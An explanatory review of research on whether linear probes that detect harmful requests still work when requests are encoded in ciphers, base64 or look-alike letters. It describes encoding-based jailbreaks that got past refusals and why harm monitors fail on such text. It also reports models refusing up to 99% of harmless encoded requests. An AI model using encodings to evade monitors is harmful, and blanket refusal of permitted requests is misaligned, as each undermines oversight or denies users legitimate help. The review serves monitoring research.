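# Do probes trained on plain harmful requests recognise the same requests when they are encoded?

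## Encoded requests, internal activations and linear probes

Companies train large language models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets an answer anyway, and some jailbreaks put the request into a code that the model can read. An *encoded request* is one whose characters have been transformed by a reversible rule, and *plaintext* is the same request in ordinary writing. A person who knows the code recognises both as the same request, but it is an open question whether a model treats them as the same internally.

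Researchers study this question with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers a model produces while processing a prompt, then compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers train the probe on harmful and harmless requests in plaintext, then test it on encoded requests. It often fails, and they disagree about why. Part of the disagreement is about what an encoding does to the text a model receives.

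### One word in several forms

| Form | "bread" becomes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| base64 | YnJlYWQ= | rewrites every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64 |
| ROT13 | oernq | moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet |
| Caesar cipher, shift of three | euhdg | moves each letter three places |
| reversed characters | daerb | writes the letters backwards |
| leetspeak | br34d | swaps letters for digits that resemble them |

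These rules differ in how regular they are. In ROT13, "bread" is oernq wherever it appears. In base64, the result depends on where the word falls in the groups of three bytes, so "bread" alone becomes YnJlYWQ=, but with a space in front it becomes IGJyZWFk. Leetspeak has no standard form. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, used a mapping that also turns B into 8 and turns both I and L into 1, so strictly speaking nobody can reverse it without guessing.

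A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the model receives a sequence of token numbers rather than letters. Most current models use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the tokenizer's designers split a large body of text into single bytes, merge the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeat. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text. Common words become single tokens, but a string like oernq is rare in ordinary text, so few merges apply and it stays in short fragments.

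Zychlinski and Kainan put a 613-character English passage through a Caesar cipher, which left its length unchanged but more than doubled its token count under the GPT-4o tokenizer, from 128 to 294. They then encoded about 20,000 prompts in five ways and found that a cut-off of between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, separated encoded from ordinary text with at least 99% accuracy. This matters for probes because a classifier can easily detect that a text is encoded without any access to its meaning.

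Small edits also change the tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives the example of a short English question with its capitalisation scrambled. The Gemma-2 tokenizer splits the original into nine tokens and the scrambled version into thirteen, and only four of the original nine remain.

Unfamiliar tokens do not by themselves make text unreadable to a model, however. Zheng and colleagues split ordinary English into single characters and fed it to instruction-tuned models. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 90.8% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 62.0%. So the main obstacle in a cipher is probably undoing the substitution, though fragmentation can also add considerable difficulty. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports that Bacon's cipher,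 which writes each letter as five symbols, each an A or a B, multiplies the number of tokens by 7.93. The models in that study struggled with the cipher although its rule is simple. The paper offers two explanations, the increase in tokens and the cipher's rarity in training text.

*Decoding ability* is how often a model writes out the plaintext of an encoded request when asked. It varies by model and by encoding, so it can't be assumed. None of the open models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode ROT13. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not decode base64 either, though two larger Qwen models could be tested on it.

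### Kinds of encoding

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, sort encodings into three groups, which make a useful map.

*Byte and character ciphers* replace every character, or the bytes that represent it, with other symbols. They include Base64, hexadecimal, binary, Morse code, ROT13 and the Caesar ciphers. Almost none of the original tokens remain, and a model must know the encoding rule to recover the words.

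*Order changes* rearrange the characters without replacing them. Reversing the letters of a whole sentence breaks up its words, much as a cipher does. Reversing only the word order leaves each word intact, so a probe that responds to vocabulary could still recognise the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat reversed word order as a control and draw no conclusion about decoding from it.

*Surface changes* alter the underlying characters but leave the text readable to people. Someone might replace the Latin "a" in "bread" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, use the wide letters designed for East Asian typesetting, stack accents on the letters, or insert invisible zero-width characters between them. Leetspeak is also a surface change because it replaces letters with digits that look like them.

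Some prompts use *mixed formats*, in which only part of the text is encoded or several transformations are combined. Zychlinski and Kainan found that ordinary text around an encoded passage raises the average number of characters per token and can hide the passage, so they moved a window of a few tokens along the prompt and measured each stretch separately. Nearly every test in this field is mixed in a weaker sense, because researchers usually place the encoded text inside a *wrapper*, a plain sentence saying that an encoding is in use. Zhang and colleagues use a wrapper that names the encoding but does not ask the model to decode it. A model or probe may react to the wrapper alone, and one can test for this by putting plaintext inside the same wrapper and seeing what changes.

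### Activations, layers and positions

Once the tokenizer has done its work, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors are the model's *activations*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the arithmetic. Write x(i, l) for the vector at token position i on entering layer l. The layer makes two additions:

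y(i, l) = x(i, l) + attention(x(1, l), …, x(i, l))

x(i, l+1) = y(i, l) + MLP(y(i, l))

The attention step brings in information from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes each position separately. Each layer adds to what it receives, and researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*.

The information available in a model's activations depends on the layer and the token position. Information about a request can build up over the layers, so a middle layer may hold something that the first layer lacks. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request, while the vector at the first token cannot reflect what follows. In chat models, a few formatting tokens after the user's text mark where the reply begins, and the vectors at these tokens can also reflect the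 whole request.

Researchers therefore have to choose where in the model to read activations, and their choices differ quite a lot. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, mostly read the last token at the last layer. Zhang and colleagues, who studied two safety classifiers (separate models that label a request safe or unsafe), read two positions at each of 32 layers. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, averaged the last token's vectors over all layers in their main experiments. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, joined the activations of all layers into one long vector and scored every token as it arrived. They got better results from the outputs of the attention and MLP steps than from the residual stream. Two linear probes on the same model may therefore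 use different activations, and a failure at one layer and position is only weak evidence about the others.

### Two ways to fit a direction

A probe measures activations along a *direction*, a vector in the same space. The simplest way to find one is to average:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Here mean(harmful) is the average activation over a set of harmful requests at one layer and position, and mean(harmless) is the corresponding average for harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues computed such averages from 128 requests of each kind.

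Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3), with a mean of (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives v = (3, 0). The probe scores a new activation by multiplying it by v entry by entry and adding the results, so (4, 5) scores 3 × 4 + 0 × 5 = 12. The midpoint between the two means, (2.5, 2), scores 7.5. If 7.5 is the threshold, the probe labels the new request harmful. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

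The same vector can be added to the activations or subtracted from them to change the model's behaviour, in which case it is called a *steering vector*. Arditi and colleagues used a steering vector, together with a method that erases the direction from the activations, to switch refusals on and off.

The other common method is logistic regression. Its formula, in the version that Kirch and colleagues use, is

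p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w a list of weights, b a constant, and w · x the weighted sum of the kind just worked out. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p behaves like a probability that the request belongs to the target class. A fitting procedure adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the training labels as well as possible. The direction is then w.

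The two methods can produce different probes. The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression also depends on how the examples scatter around those centres and can use any small regularity that helps separate them. This makes logistic regression better at separating the training set, but also more likely to fit chance patterns in it. With thousands of numbers per activation and a couple of hundred examples, some weighted sum will separate almost any two sets of prompts, whatever their labels. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore almost no evidence that a probe detects harmfulness.

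### Ranking and thresholds

Most of these studies summarise a probe's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score harmless examples above harmful ones.

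Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests the scores 3.1, 1.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7. Pairing each harmful request with each harmless one makes nine pairs. The scores 3.1 and 1.8 are higher than all three harmless scores, and 0.4 is higher than two of them. The harmful request therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89.

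If an encoding pushed all the activations the same way, every score might fall by 5. The order would stay the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.89. But a threshold of 1, which used to catch two of the three harmful requests with one false alarm, would now flag nothing. A probe can therefore still rank requests well but fail to flag harmful ones until someone resets the threshold.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on base models from four families and tested them on later models trained from those bases. The probes ranked requests about as well as before, even though the relevant direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. However, a threshold set on one dataset failed to carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.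 Because thresholds can fail in this way, He et al. report both the AUROC and the share of harmful cases that a probe catches when it raises false alarms on only 1% of harmless ones. Zhang et al. set the threshold using the scores of harmless prompts in the same encoding, so that a shift common to both classes cancels out.

### The transfer test

In a *transfer test*, a researcher trains a probe on the model's activations for plaintext requests, then applies it without retraining to the activations for encoded requests. This tests whether an encoded request shifts the activations in the same way as its plaintext.

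The probe is not given encoded examples to learn from, because a refitted probe can succeed without the model decoding anything. Suppose a probe has to tell cooking questions from weather reports, and most of the cooking questions begin with "How". In base64, an opening "How" always becomes "SG93", so a probe fitted on base64 examples could score well by responding to those four characters, even if the model cannot decode a single word. Zhang and colleagues call refitting circular for this reason. A refitted probe tests whether anything in the activations separates the two sets of strings, and a high score does not show that the model has understood them.

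Freezing the probe's weights prevents much of this, because a probe trained on plain text has had no training on encoded strings such as "SG93". It doesn't prevent all false positives, though. In a study of nineteen encodings, Zhang and colleagues found that most apparent successes disappeared after controlling for length, chance and memory. Memory matters because the encoded prompts are usually encoded copies of the training prompts. If a model does decode them, the probe may be recognising a particular request from its training data rather than harm in general. A careful test uses *held-out items*, which are requests that did not appear in any form in the probe's training data.

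### Mismatched generalisation

Interest in encoded requests goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study of model behaviour that predates most of the probing work. It tested 30 kinds of jailbreak on the leading models of the time. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of 32 harmful prompts when they were encoded in base64, compared with 3% in plaintext. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the base64 versions, and 91% of its replies were too unclear to count either way. Wei and colleagues attributed the pattern to *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining on a vast and varied body of text teaches a model to read base64, but safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs and probably included no base64, so the model can understand requests that its safety training doesn't cover. They had no access to the models' internals and offered this explanation as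 a hypothesis.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) shows a later model, o1, decoding a ROT13 request letter by letter in its written reasoning, recognising that the policy disallows it, and refusing. But a refusal does not always mean that the model has recognised the request as harmful. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues sent four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters harmful requests written in look-alike letters, together with harmless requests on the same themes. The models refused 91% to 99% of the harmful requests, but also 30% to 99% of the harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 99% of both, although in plaintext it had refused 92% of the harmful requests and only 10% of the harmless ones.

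Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model has detected the harm in an encoded request, so researchers turned to activations. Probes trained on plaintext requests often fail on encoded ones, and researchers have three explanations. The first, based on results from He and colleagues, is that the model has not decoded the request, and that the same probe will work once the model has learned to read the code. The second, from Wang and colleagues, is that the probe learns the phrasing and trigger words of harmful requests, so it has little to detect when an encoding removes them. The third is based on Kirch and colleagues' finding that different jailbreaks rely on different internal features, so a direction that works for one kind of prompt may miss another.

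## The view that a probe works once the model can decode the request

According to the first explanation, a model represents harm by what a request means, however it is written. If the model can decode an encoded request, its activations should be similar to those for the plaintext, and a probe trained on plaintext should score the two alike. If the model cannot decode the request, its activations contain no information about the harm, so no probe could detect it.

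Translation gives one reason to expect a probe to work once the model can decode the request. A French request and its English original share few tokens, so a probe that depended on English wording should do badly on French. He et al. trained one probe only on English conversations and another on an equal number of conversations in many languages, with biological weapons as the harmful topic. On non-English conversations, the English-only probe had an AUROC of 0.9966 and the multilingual one 0.9974. The model had learned these languages in its ordinary training, and nobody had adjusted it to make the probe work. Some of the success may come from technical terms and disease names, which often look alike across languages, but that seems unlikely to explain nearly all of it.

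There is also evidence that models undo substitutions internally. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the tokens in a prompt's worked examples with unrelated ones. They compared a version in which each token had its own fixed replacement, which a reader could in principle reverse, with an irreversible one. The models did better with the reversible version, even though the text looks equally scrambled in both. Fang and colleagues also found signs of the decoded input in the models' internal representations.

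Neither result involves a harmfulness probe on encoded text. The main evidence for that comes from He and colleagues' experiment with five ciphers.

### How the probe works

He and colleagues wanted a cheap monitor that could run while a model is replying. Their probe for biological weapons works in four steps:

1. At each token, it computes a weighted sum of the attention outputs from all layers, which is the token's score.
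2. It averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens, so that every position has a smoothed score.
3. In training, it averages the eight highest smoothed scores to get one score for the conversation, and the fitting procedure compares this with the conversation's label.
4. In use, it keeps a running average in which the newest smoothed score has a weight of 10%.

A penalty during training also discourages sharp swings in the scores of harmless conversations. The penalty and the eight-score average are meant to stop a single alarming word from deciding the result. The average is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the 16-token windows overlap. One token with a very high score raises the scores of 16 consecutive windows, enough to fill all eight places in the average.

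The probe was trained on conversations from a collection of attacks in which the user has the model piece a request together from parts or asks it to disguise its answer. Its training data therefore included some obfuscated text, though He and colleagues chose ciphers that are rare in models' own training data.

### Five ciphers, before and after fine-tuning

For each cipher, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on everyday chatbot conversations with both sides encoded, along with examples that explained the encoding and decoding rules. They trained it for 1,000 steps of 32 examples each and stored the changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that one can attach or remove. They then applied the existing probe, without retraining it, to encoded conversations with and without the adapter.

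| Cipher | Rule | AUROC without adapter | AUROC with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII decimal | writes each character as its code number, so "hello" becomes 104_101_108_108_111 | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Fibonacci permutation | reorders the letters of each word by a fixed rule, giving "lleho" | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Polybius square | writes each letter as its row and column in a shuffled grid, giving 3214313134 | 0.615 | 0.971 |
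| Adjacent swap | swaps neighbouring letters, giving "ehllo" | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| WALNUT50 | replaces each letter using a fixed shuffled alphabet | 0.615 | 0.987 |

On plaintext the same probe scored 0.999. The paper's abstract reports "over 98.85%" for encoded text, but that describes only the best cases, and the probe scored nearly two points lower on the Polybius square. He and colleagues tried three other ways of combining the token scores. Those probes scored between 0.57 and 0.67 without the adapter and between 0.96 and 0.99 with it, so the result doesn't depend on the details of their design.

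This comparison is strong because only the model differs between the two columns. The probe and the cipher are the same, and so are the text's length, characters and tokens. If the probe were responding to some accidental property of the ciphertext, that property would also have been present before the fine-tuning, when the probe scored about 0.61. The most natural reading, which He and colleagues also give, is that the model learned to decode the cipher and its activations then contained what the probe had learned to detect in plaintext.

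The recovery is not quite complete. An AUROC of 0.999 means the probe misranks one pair in a thousand, while the scores with the adapter mean it misranks between 11 and 29. He and colleagues call the probe "plug-and-play" after fine-tuning, but they report only AUROC for the ciphers, so it is unclear whether a threshold set on plaintext would still work.

The scores without the adapter are also slightly better than guessing. This may be because some properties of a conversation, most obviously its length, survive any of these ciphers. Adjacent swaps gave the highest average score across the four probes, perhaps because the model can already recognise a few words with their letters swapped.

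### What the experiment leaves open

He and colleagues do not state whether they encoded the harmless conversations as well as the harmful ones. They write that they applied each cipher to "user-turn text", which suggests that they encoded both. If so, the presence of a cipher cannot separate the two classes, and the high scores must come from content. If they encoded only the harmful conversations, the result would be much weaker, because the fine-tuning might have moved the activations for all ciphertext towards the harmful side of the probe. The AUROC would then rise even if the probe had detected nothing about harm. Reporting the probe's scores on harmless encoded conversations would show whether this had happened.

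It is also unclear whether the probe detected harm in the request or in the reply. The probe scores whole exchanges, and the paper does not specify whether the replies in the cipher test were in plaintext or encoded. Plaintext replies probably do not explain the result, because the probe should have recognised harmful ones before the fine-tuning too, when its scores were close to chance. Encoded replies are harder to rule out, because the fine-tuning taught the model to answer in cipher and the probe may have been responding partly to those answers. If so, the result would still support the idea that decoding restores the signal, but it would not show that a probe can recognise an encoded request before the model has replied.

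The conversations are also long, averaging about 3,000 tokens across the paper's weapons datasets. This gives a probe many chances to detect a decoded phrase, even if the model decodes much of the text badly. Most other tests of encoded requests use a sentence or two, where a few decoding errors could remove the whole signal. The AUROC might therefore be lower for short requests, even with the same model and cipher.

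The training conversations and the harmful test conversations may overlap, since both draw on earlier work by the same group of researchers. He and colleagues treat them as separate datasets but report no check for near-duplicates in the cipher test. If there were near-duplicates, the probe's results might reflect memorised training examples, but it could hardly recognise an encoded conversation unless the model had decoded it. Overlap would therefore undermine the claim that the probe detects harm in general but have little effect on the claim about decoding.

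The choice of harmless conversations probably matters more than any of this. He and colleagues have two test sets for biological weapons. One combines 7,000 harmful conversations with 11,000 ordinary ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The other contains only conversations about biology, some acceptable and some not. They do not name the set used for the ciphers, but it was probably the WildChat one, because the plaintext score was 0.999 and the average over both sets was only 0.982. Few everyday conversations are about pathogens, so a probe could do very well on the WildChat set by detecting the topic.

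The same probe was much less reliable when the harmless conversations were also about biology. On a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, it scored 96.0% on the WildChat set and 68.3% on the biology set. He and colleagues also wrote 448 innocent prompts using 64 alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, and all the probes did worse on these. So the cipher experiment shows fairly convincingly that decoding restores information about a conversation's topic. It is less certain that decoding restores a representation of harm itself, because a model that decodes a cipher recovers the vocabulary along with the meaning.

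Finally, the fine-tuning may have done more than teach a cipher. It adjusted every linear layer and used examples that explicitly linked encoded text to plaintext. A model trained this way might produce more similar activations for the two than a model that had learned base64 from web pages. Fine-tuning a model on one cipher and testing it on another would check part of this. If the score stayed near 0.61, general effects of the fine-tuning could not explain the rise. He and colleagues report no such test. They also don't report how often the model could write out the plaintext before or after the fine-tuning, so they infer its decoding ability from the same probe scores they use that ability to explain.

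### Which encodings models can decode

If transfer depends on decoding, it should differ greatly between models, because their decoding ability does. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the size most probing studies use, can decode few ciphers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang et al.) tested four such models, and none could read base64. All four could read look-alike letters, with decoding rates between 0.88 and 0.98. Three decoded Unicode's mathematical bold letters perfectly, but Mistral-7B could not read them at all. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang et al.) reported a decoding rate of zero for Llama-3.1-8B on 12 of 19 encodings and for Mistral-7B on 14.

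Larger models from 2024 could decode common ciphers. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* gave five models one worked example per cipher, asked them to reason step by step, and scored their answers by averaging three measures of similarity to the plaintext. On harmless text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 on the Caesar cipher and 0.98 on Morse code, and GPT-4o scored 0.96 and 0.94. Both failed on rarer ciphers, scoring 0.12 and 0.09 on the Vigenère cipher, which uses a keyword to vary the shift from letter to letter. The paper concludes that models can decode only ciphers that occur in their training text.

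Researchers should measure decoding ability on harmless text, because decoding rates on harmful requests can understate the ability of models with strong safety training. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 99% of the harmless Caesar texts exactly but only 64% of the harmful instructions. The paper attributes the drop to safety training, which makes the model refuse some of the decoding tasks. A refusal counts as a failure to decode, although the model may have had to decode the text to refuse it.

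Those models could write out their reasoning, but *Base64Bench*, a benchmark posted online in October 2025, tested models on base64 without reasoning or tools. The models had to encode and decode 1,700 strings, from common phrases to long random sequences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, got 65.8%. With small errors allowed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 91.6%. It also perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters, which it could not have done by remembering common words. Models with 8 billion parameters did very poorly, though they could handle some familiar words and phrases.

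The best figures for models from 2026 come from *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten cipher tasks repeatedly during the second half of August. Each task gave the model a rule and one encoded word. The rules included reversing the alphabet, multiplying each letter's number before shifting it, and shifting each letter by an amount that depended on its position. Some answers were deliberately misspelt so that a model could not succeed by guessing a likely word. GPT-5.5 solved every task, both DeepSeek V4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.99, and nine of the 17 models scored above 0.9. The weakest were mostly smaller or older models, such as GPT-5.4 Mini with 0.11 and Command R+ with zero.

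Some of the low scores are weak evidence about decoding ability, because Cummins-Mburu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it contained anything besides the decoded word. They note that Anthropic's models often added their reasoning despite the instructions, which probably explains why Claude Fable 5 scored 0.15 while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.85. The tasks are also easier than reading an encoded request, because they involve a single word and the prompt states the rule.

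Telling the model the rule, or at least that a cipher is in use, seems to affect whether it decodes the text. *Rashid* (2026) used ciphers to disguise text as an unknown language and asked a model to translate it using a few examples. The paper judges it "vanishingly unlikely" that the model deciphered the text internally under those conditions.

Writing in a cipher is a different skill from reading one. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes failed attempts to get Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models to reason in legible ROT13, although Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it. The four models may still have been able to read ROT13, since most models in *Base64Bench* decoded better than they encoded.

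### What better decoding predicts

If this view is right, a plaintext probe on Llama-3.1-8B should work for look-alike letters and fail for base64. On the largest current models, such a probe should work for base64 and simple letter substitutions without any fine-tuning, and it should fail on fewer encodings as models improve. *Base64Bench* and *GardenBench* can't confirm this, because they scored the models' answers and did not examine activations.

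The prediction also depends on when the model decodes the request. Some models may decode a request only by writing it out letter by letter in their reasoning. The activations at the end of the request would then contain little about its meaning, and a probe applied there would fail even though the model later decoded it. A probe that scores every token, as He and colleagues' does, could still succeed once the plaintext appeared in the reasoning. Decoding rates without written reasoning are therefore a better guide to how well a probe on the request alone will work. *GardenBench* is less useful here because some of its models wrote long chains of reasoning before answering.

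A sharper test would be to ask a model to decode each request, then check whether the probe succeeds on the requests the model decodes correctly and fails on those it garbles. If the probe failed equally often on both, decoding ability could not explain its failures. Some evidence already suggests that decoding may not be enough, since a plaintext probe did poorly in a benchmark of models fine-tuned to use ciphers. Supporters of this explanation would have to show that those models had only partly decoded the text, or that the probe measured harm poorly even in plaintext.

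## The view that probes learn the wording of harmful requests

The second explanation is that plaintext probes measure harm poorly even in plaintext, because they respond to words and phrases that harmful requests in public datasets share. If so, they should fail on an encoded request even if the model has decoded it.

The main case for this view comes from Wang and colleagues, who worked entirely with plaintext.

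### Accuracy on unfamiliar requests

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested each probe on three collections not used in training: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table gives the range across the seven models.

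| Harmful training set | Correct on familiar data | Correct on Dolly | Correct on HarmBench | Correct on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Probes that made almost no mistakes on familiar requests missed most of the harmful requests in a new collection. Using larger models did not consistently improve the results, and base models, which have had no safety training, gave similar results.

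The choice of layer to probe also made little difference. On three models, probes at the first layer classified 94% to 98% of familiar requests correctly, although a model has done little processing by then. The training collections must therefore differ in ways that can be detected with hardly any understanding of the requests.

### Words and phrasing

To find out what the probes were using, Wang and colleagues first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short sequences of words and has no access to a language model. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95. Wording is enough to tell these collections apart, though this doesn't establish that the probes rely on it.

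The next experiment tested the probes themselves. GPT-4o replaced the harmful terms in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. A probe that detects harm should label the new versions harmless, but these probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them, which suggests that the phrasing was enough to trigger a harmful label.

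GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions. On the rewritten AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the probes' accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%.

Vocabulary also affected the probes' results. The XSTest collection includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these as harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn trigger words and the phrasing of harmful instructions.

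The experiment with harmless rewrites does not establish that the probe responds only to phrasing. It measured how many rewrites crossed the probe's threshold, not whether the originals scored higher. A probe could respond to both phrasing and harm and still flag the rewrites, if the phrasing alone were enough to cross the threshold. The probe's training data also contained no harmless text phrased like AdvBench, so nothing in its training taught it to ignore that phrasing.

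### A model with almost no training

If a probe needs only the wording of harmful requests, it should work on a model that has learned nothing about harm. Maruyama and Pace tested this on Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training. They computed the difference in mean activations between harmful requests and Alpaca instructions at the same middle layer in 39 of these checkpoints.

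On familiar kinds of request, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher from the first checkpoint, when the model was still close to random initialisation. This is possible because even a random network assigns each token its own vector, so a weighted sum of activations can respond to particular tokens whether or not the model has learned what they mean.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test requests in different vocabulary with the same meaning. At the early checkpoints, the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It rose unevenly during training and was high again in the finished models. This is good evidence that one can infer almost nothing about a model's understanding from a high AUROC on familiar requests. It also suggests that the finished models had learned something the random one lacked, because their probes still worked on the new vocabulary.

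They also compared the scores of harmful requests with those of Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites. The AUROC was only about 0.5 to 0.7 near initialisation and tended to increase with training. Since the two sets have the same structure, trained models apparently represent some of the difference in content, even if the probe's threshold is in the wrong place.

On the paraphrased prompts, however, some early checkpoints again had a high AUROC, although they could hardly have understood the text. Paraphrasing only the harmless prompts probably created a new difference in style between the two classes. The recovery that Wang and colleagues found after paraphrasing may therefore be partly due to GPT-4o's style, as well as to the loss of the original phrasing.

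### Comparisons with classifiers that use only text

A fairer way to test the wording view is to train a text classifier on the same examples as the probe, then compare the two on unfamiliar prompts. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) did this on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Their test prompts were existing requests rewritten with different wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak-style additions.

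One of the text classifiers used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. For every model, it ranked requests by harmfulness better than Latent Guard did at the last token of the request. Latent Guard is an existing monitor that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Ordinary linear probes did about as well as a classifier built on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a much smaller language model computes from the text.

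These results partly support the wording view. The probes only matched sentence embeddings, so they found nothing useful in the large model's activations that a small text encoder couldn't also provide. But sentence embeddings capture some meaning as well as vocabulary, so the tie doesn't show that the probes rely on vocabulary alone.

Other comparisons favour the probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF classifiers, which use word counts, do well on some safety benchmarks when the same distinctive keywords occur in training and testing, but get much worse when the keywords are new or equally common in both classes. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

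### From a failed probe to a missing concept

The models could recognise the harm in the requests that the probes missed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and for nearly all the harmless prompts in Alpaca and Dolly. This result counts against inferring that a model has no concept of harm because a probe used wording, and Wang and colleagues do not make that inference.

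Two features of the experiment could produce the collapse even in a model with a clear internal representation of harm, though this is an argument about the design rather than a finding.

One explanation is the choice of harmless examples. Alpaca contains little about dangerous subjects, so it differs from the harmful training requests in harm, topic and phrasing, and fitting a probe doesn't favour harm over the other two. Sentence form is a plausible factor because BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are largely questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly instructions. A probe that had partly learned to separate questions from instructions would tend to label AdvBench harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes flagged at most 21% of its prompts.

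The other possible cause is the fixed threshold, which can miss harmful requests in a new collection even if the probe still ranks them above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC for these tests, so readers can't check the ranking directly, but the figures suggest that the threshold was not the only problem. Nine of their 14 probes (two for each model) flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones. No threshold could have produced that result if the harmful requests had generally scored higher. The ranking itself was poor, which makes the choice of training examples the more likely cause.

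A model may also be able to judge correctly, when asked, whether a request is harmful, but not do so every time it reads one. A probe at the end of an ordinary prompt would then miss a judgement that the model could easily make.

### Asking the model to classify first

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested a way to bring out such a judgement. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They trained and applied a linear probe at the end of this instruction, before the model had written anything. To test generalisation, they left one dataset out of training at a time and measured how well the probe ranked that dataset's malicious prompts above a shared set of harmless ones.

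The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe already did very well. For HarmBench on Llama, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The instruction did not change the wording of the request itself, so something else must have made the activations easier for a probe to use.

However, the improvement probably did not come from getting the model to assess harm, because an instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with neither label explained, worked about as well. An off-topic sentence had no effect on Llama but helped a little on Gemma. David and Fomin attribute the gain to the classification format and do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can miss usable information at the end of an ordinary request, but it is weak evidence about what that information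 represents.

### Training on more varied requests

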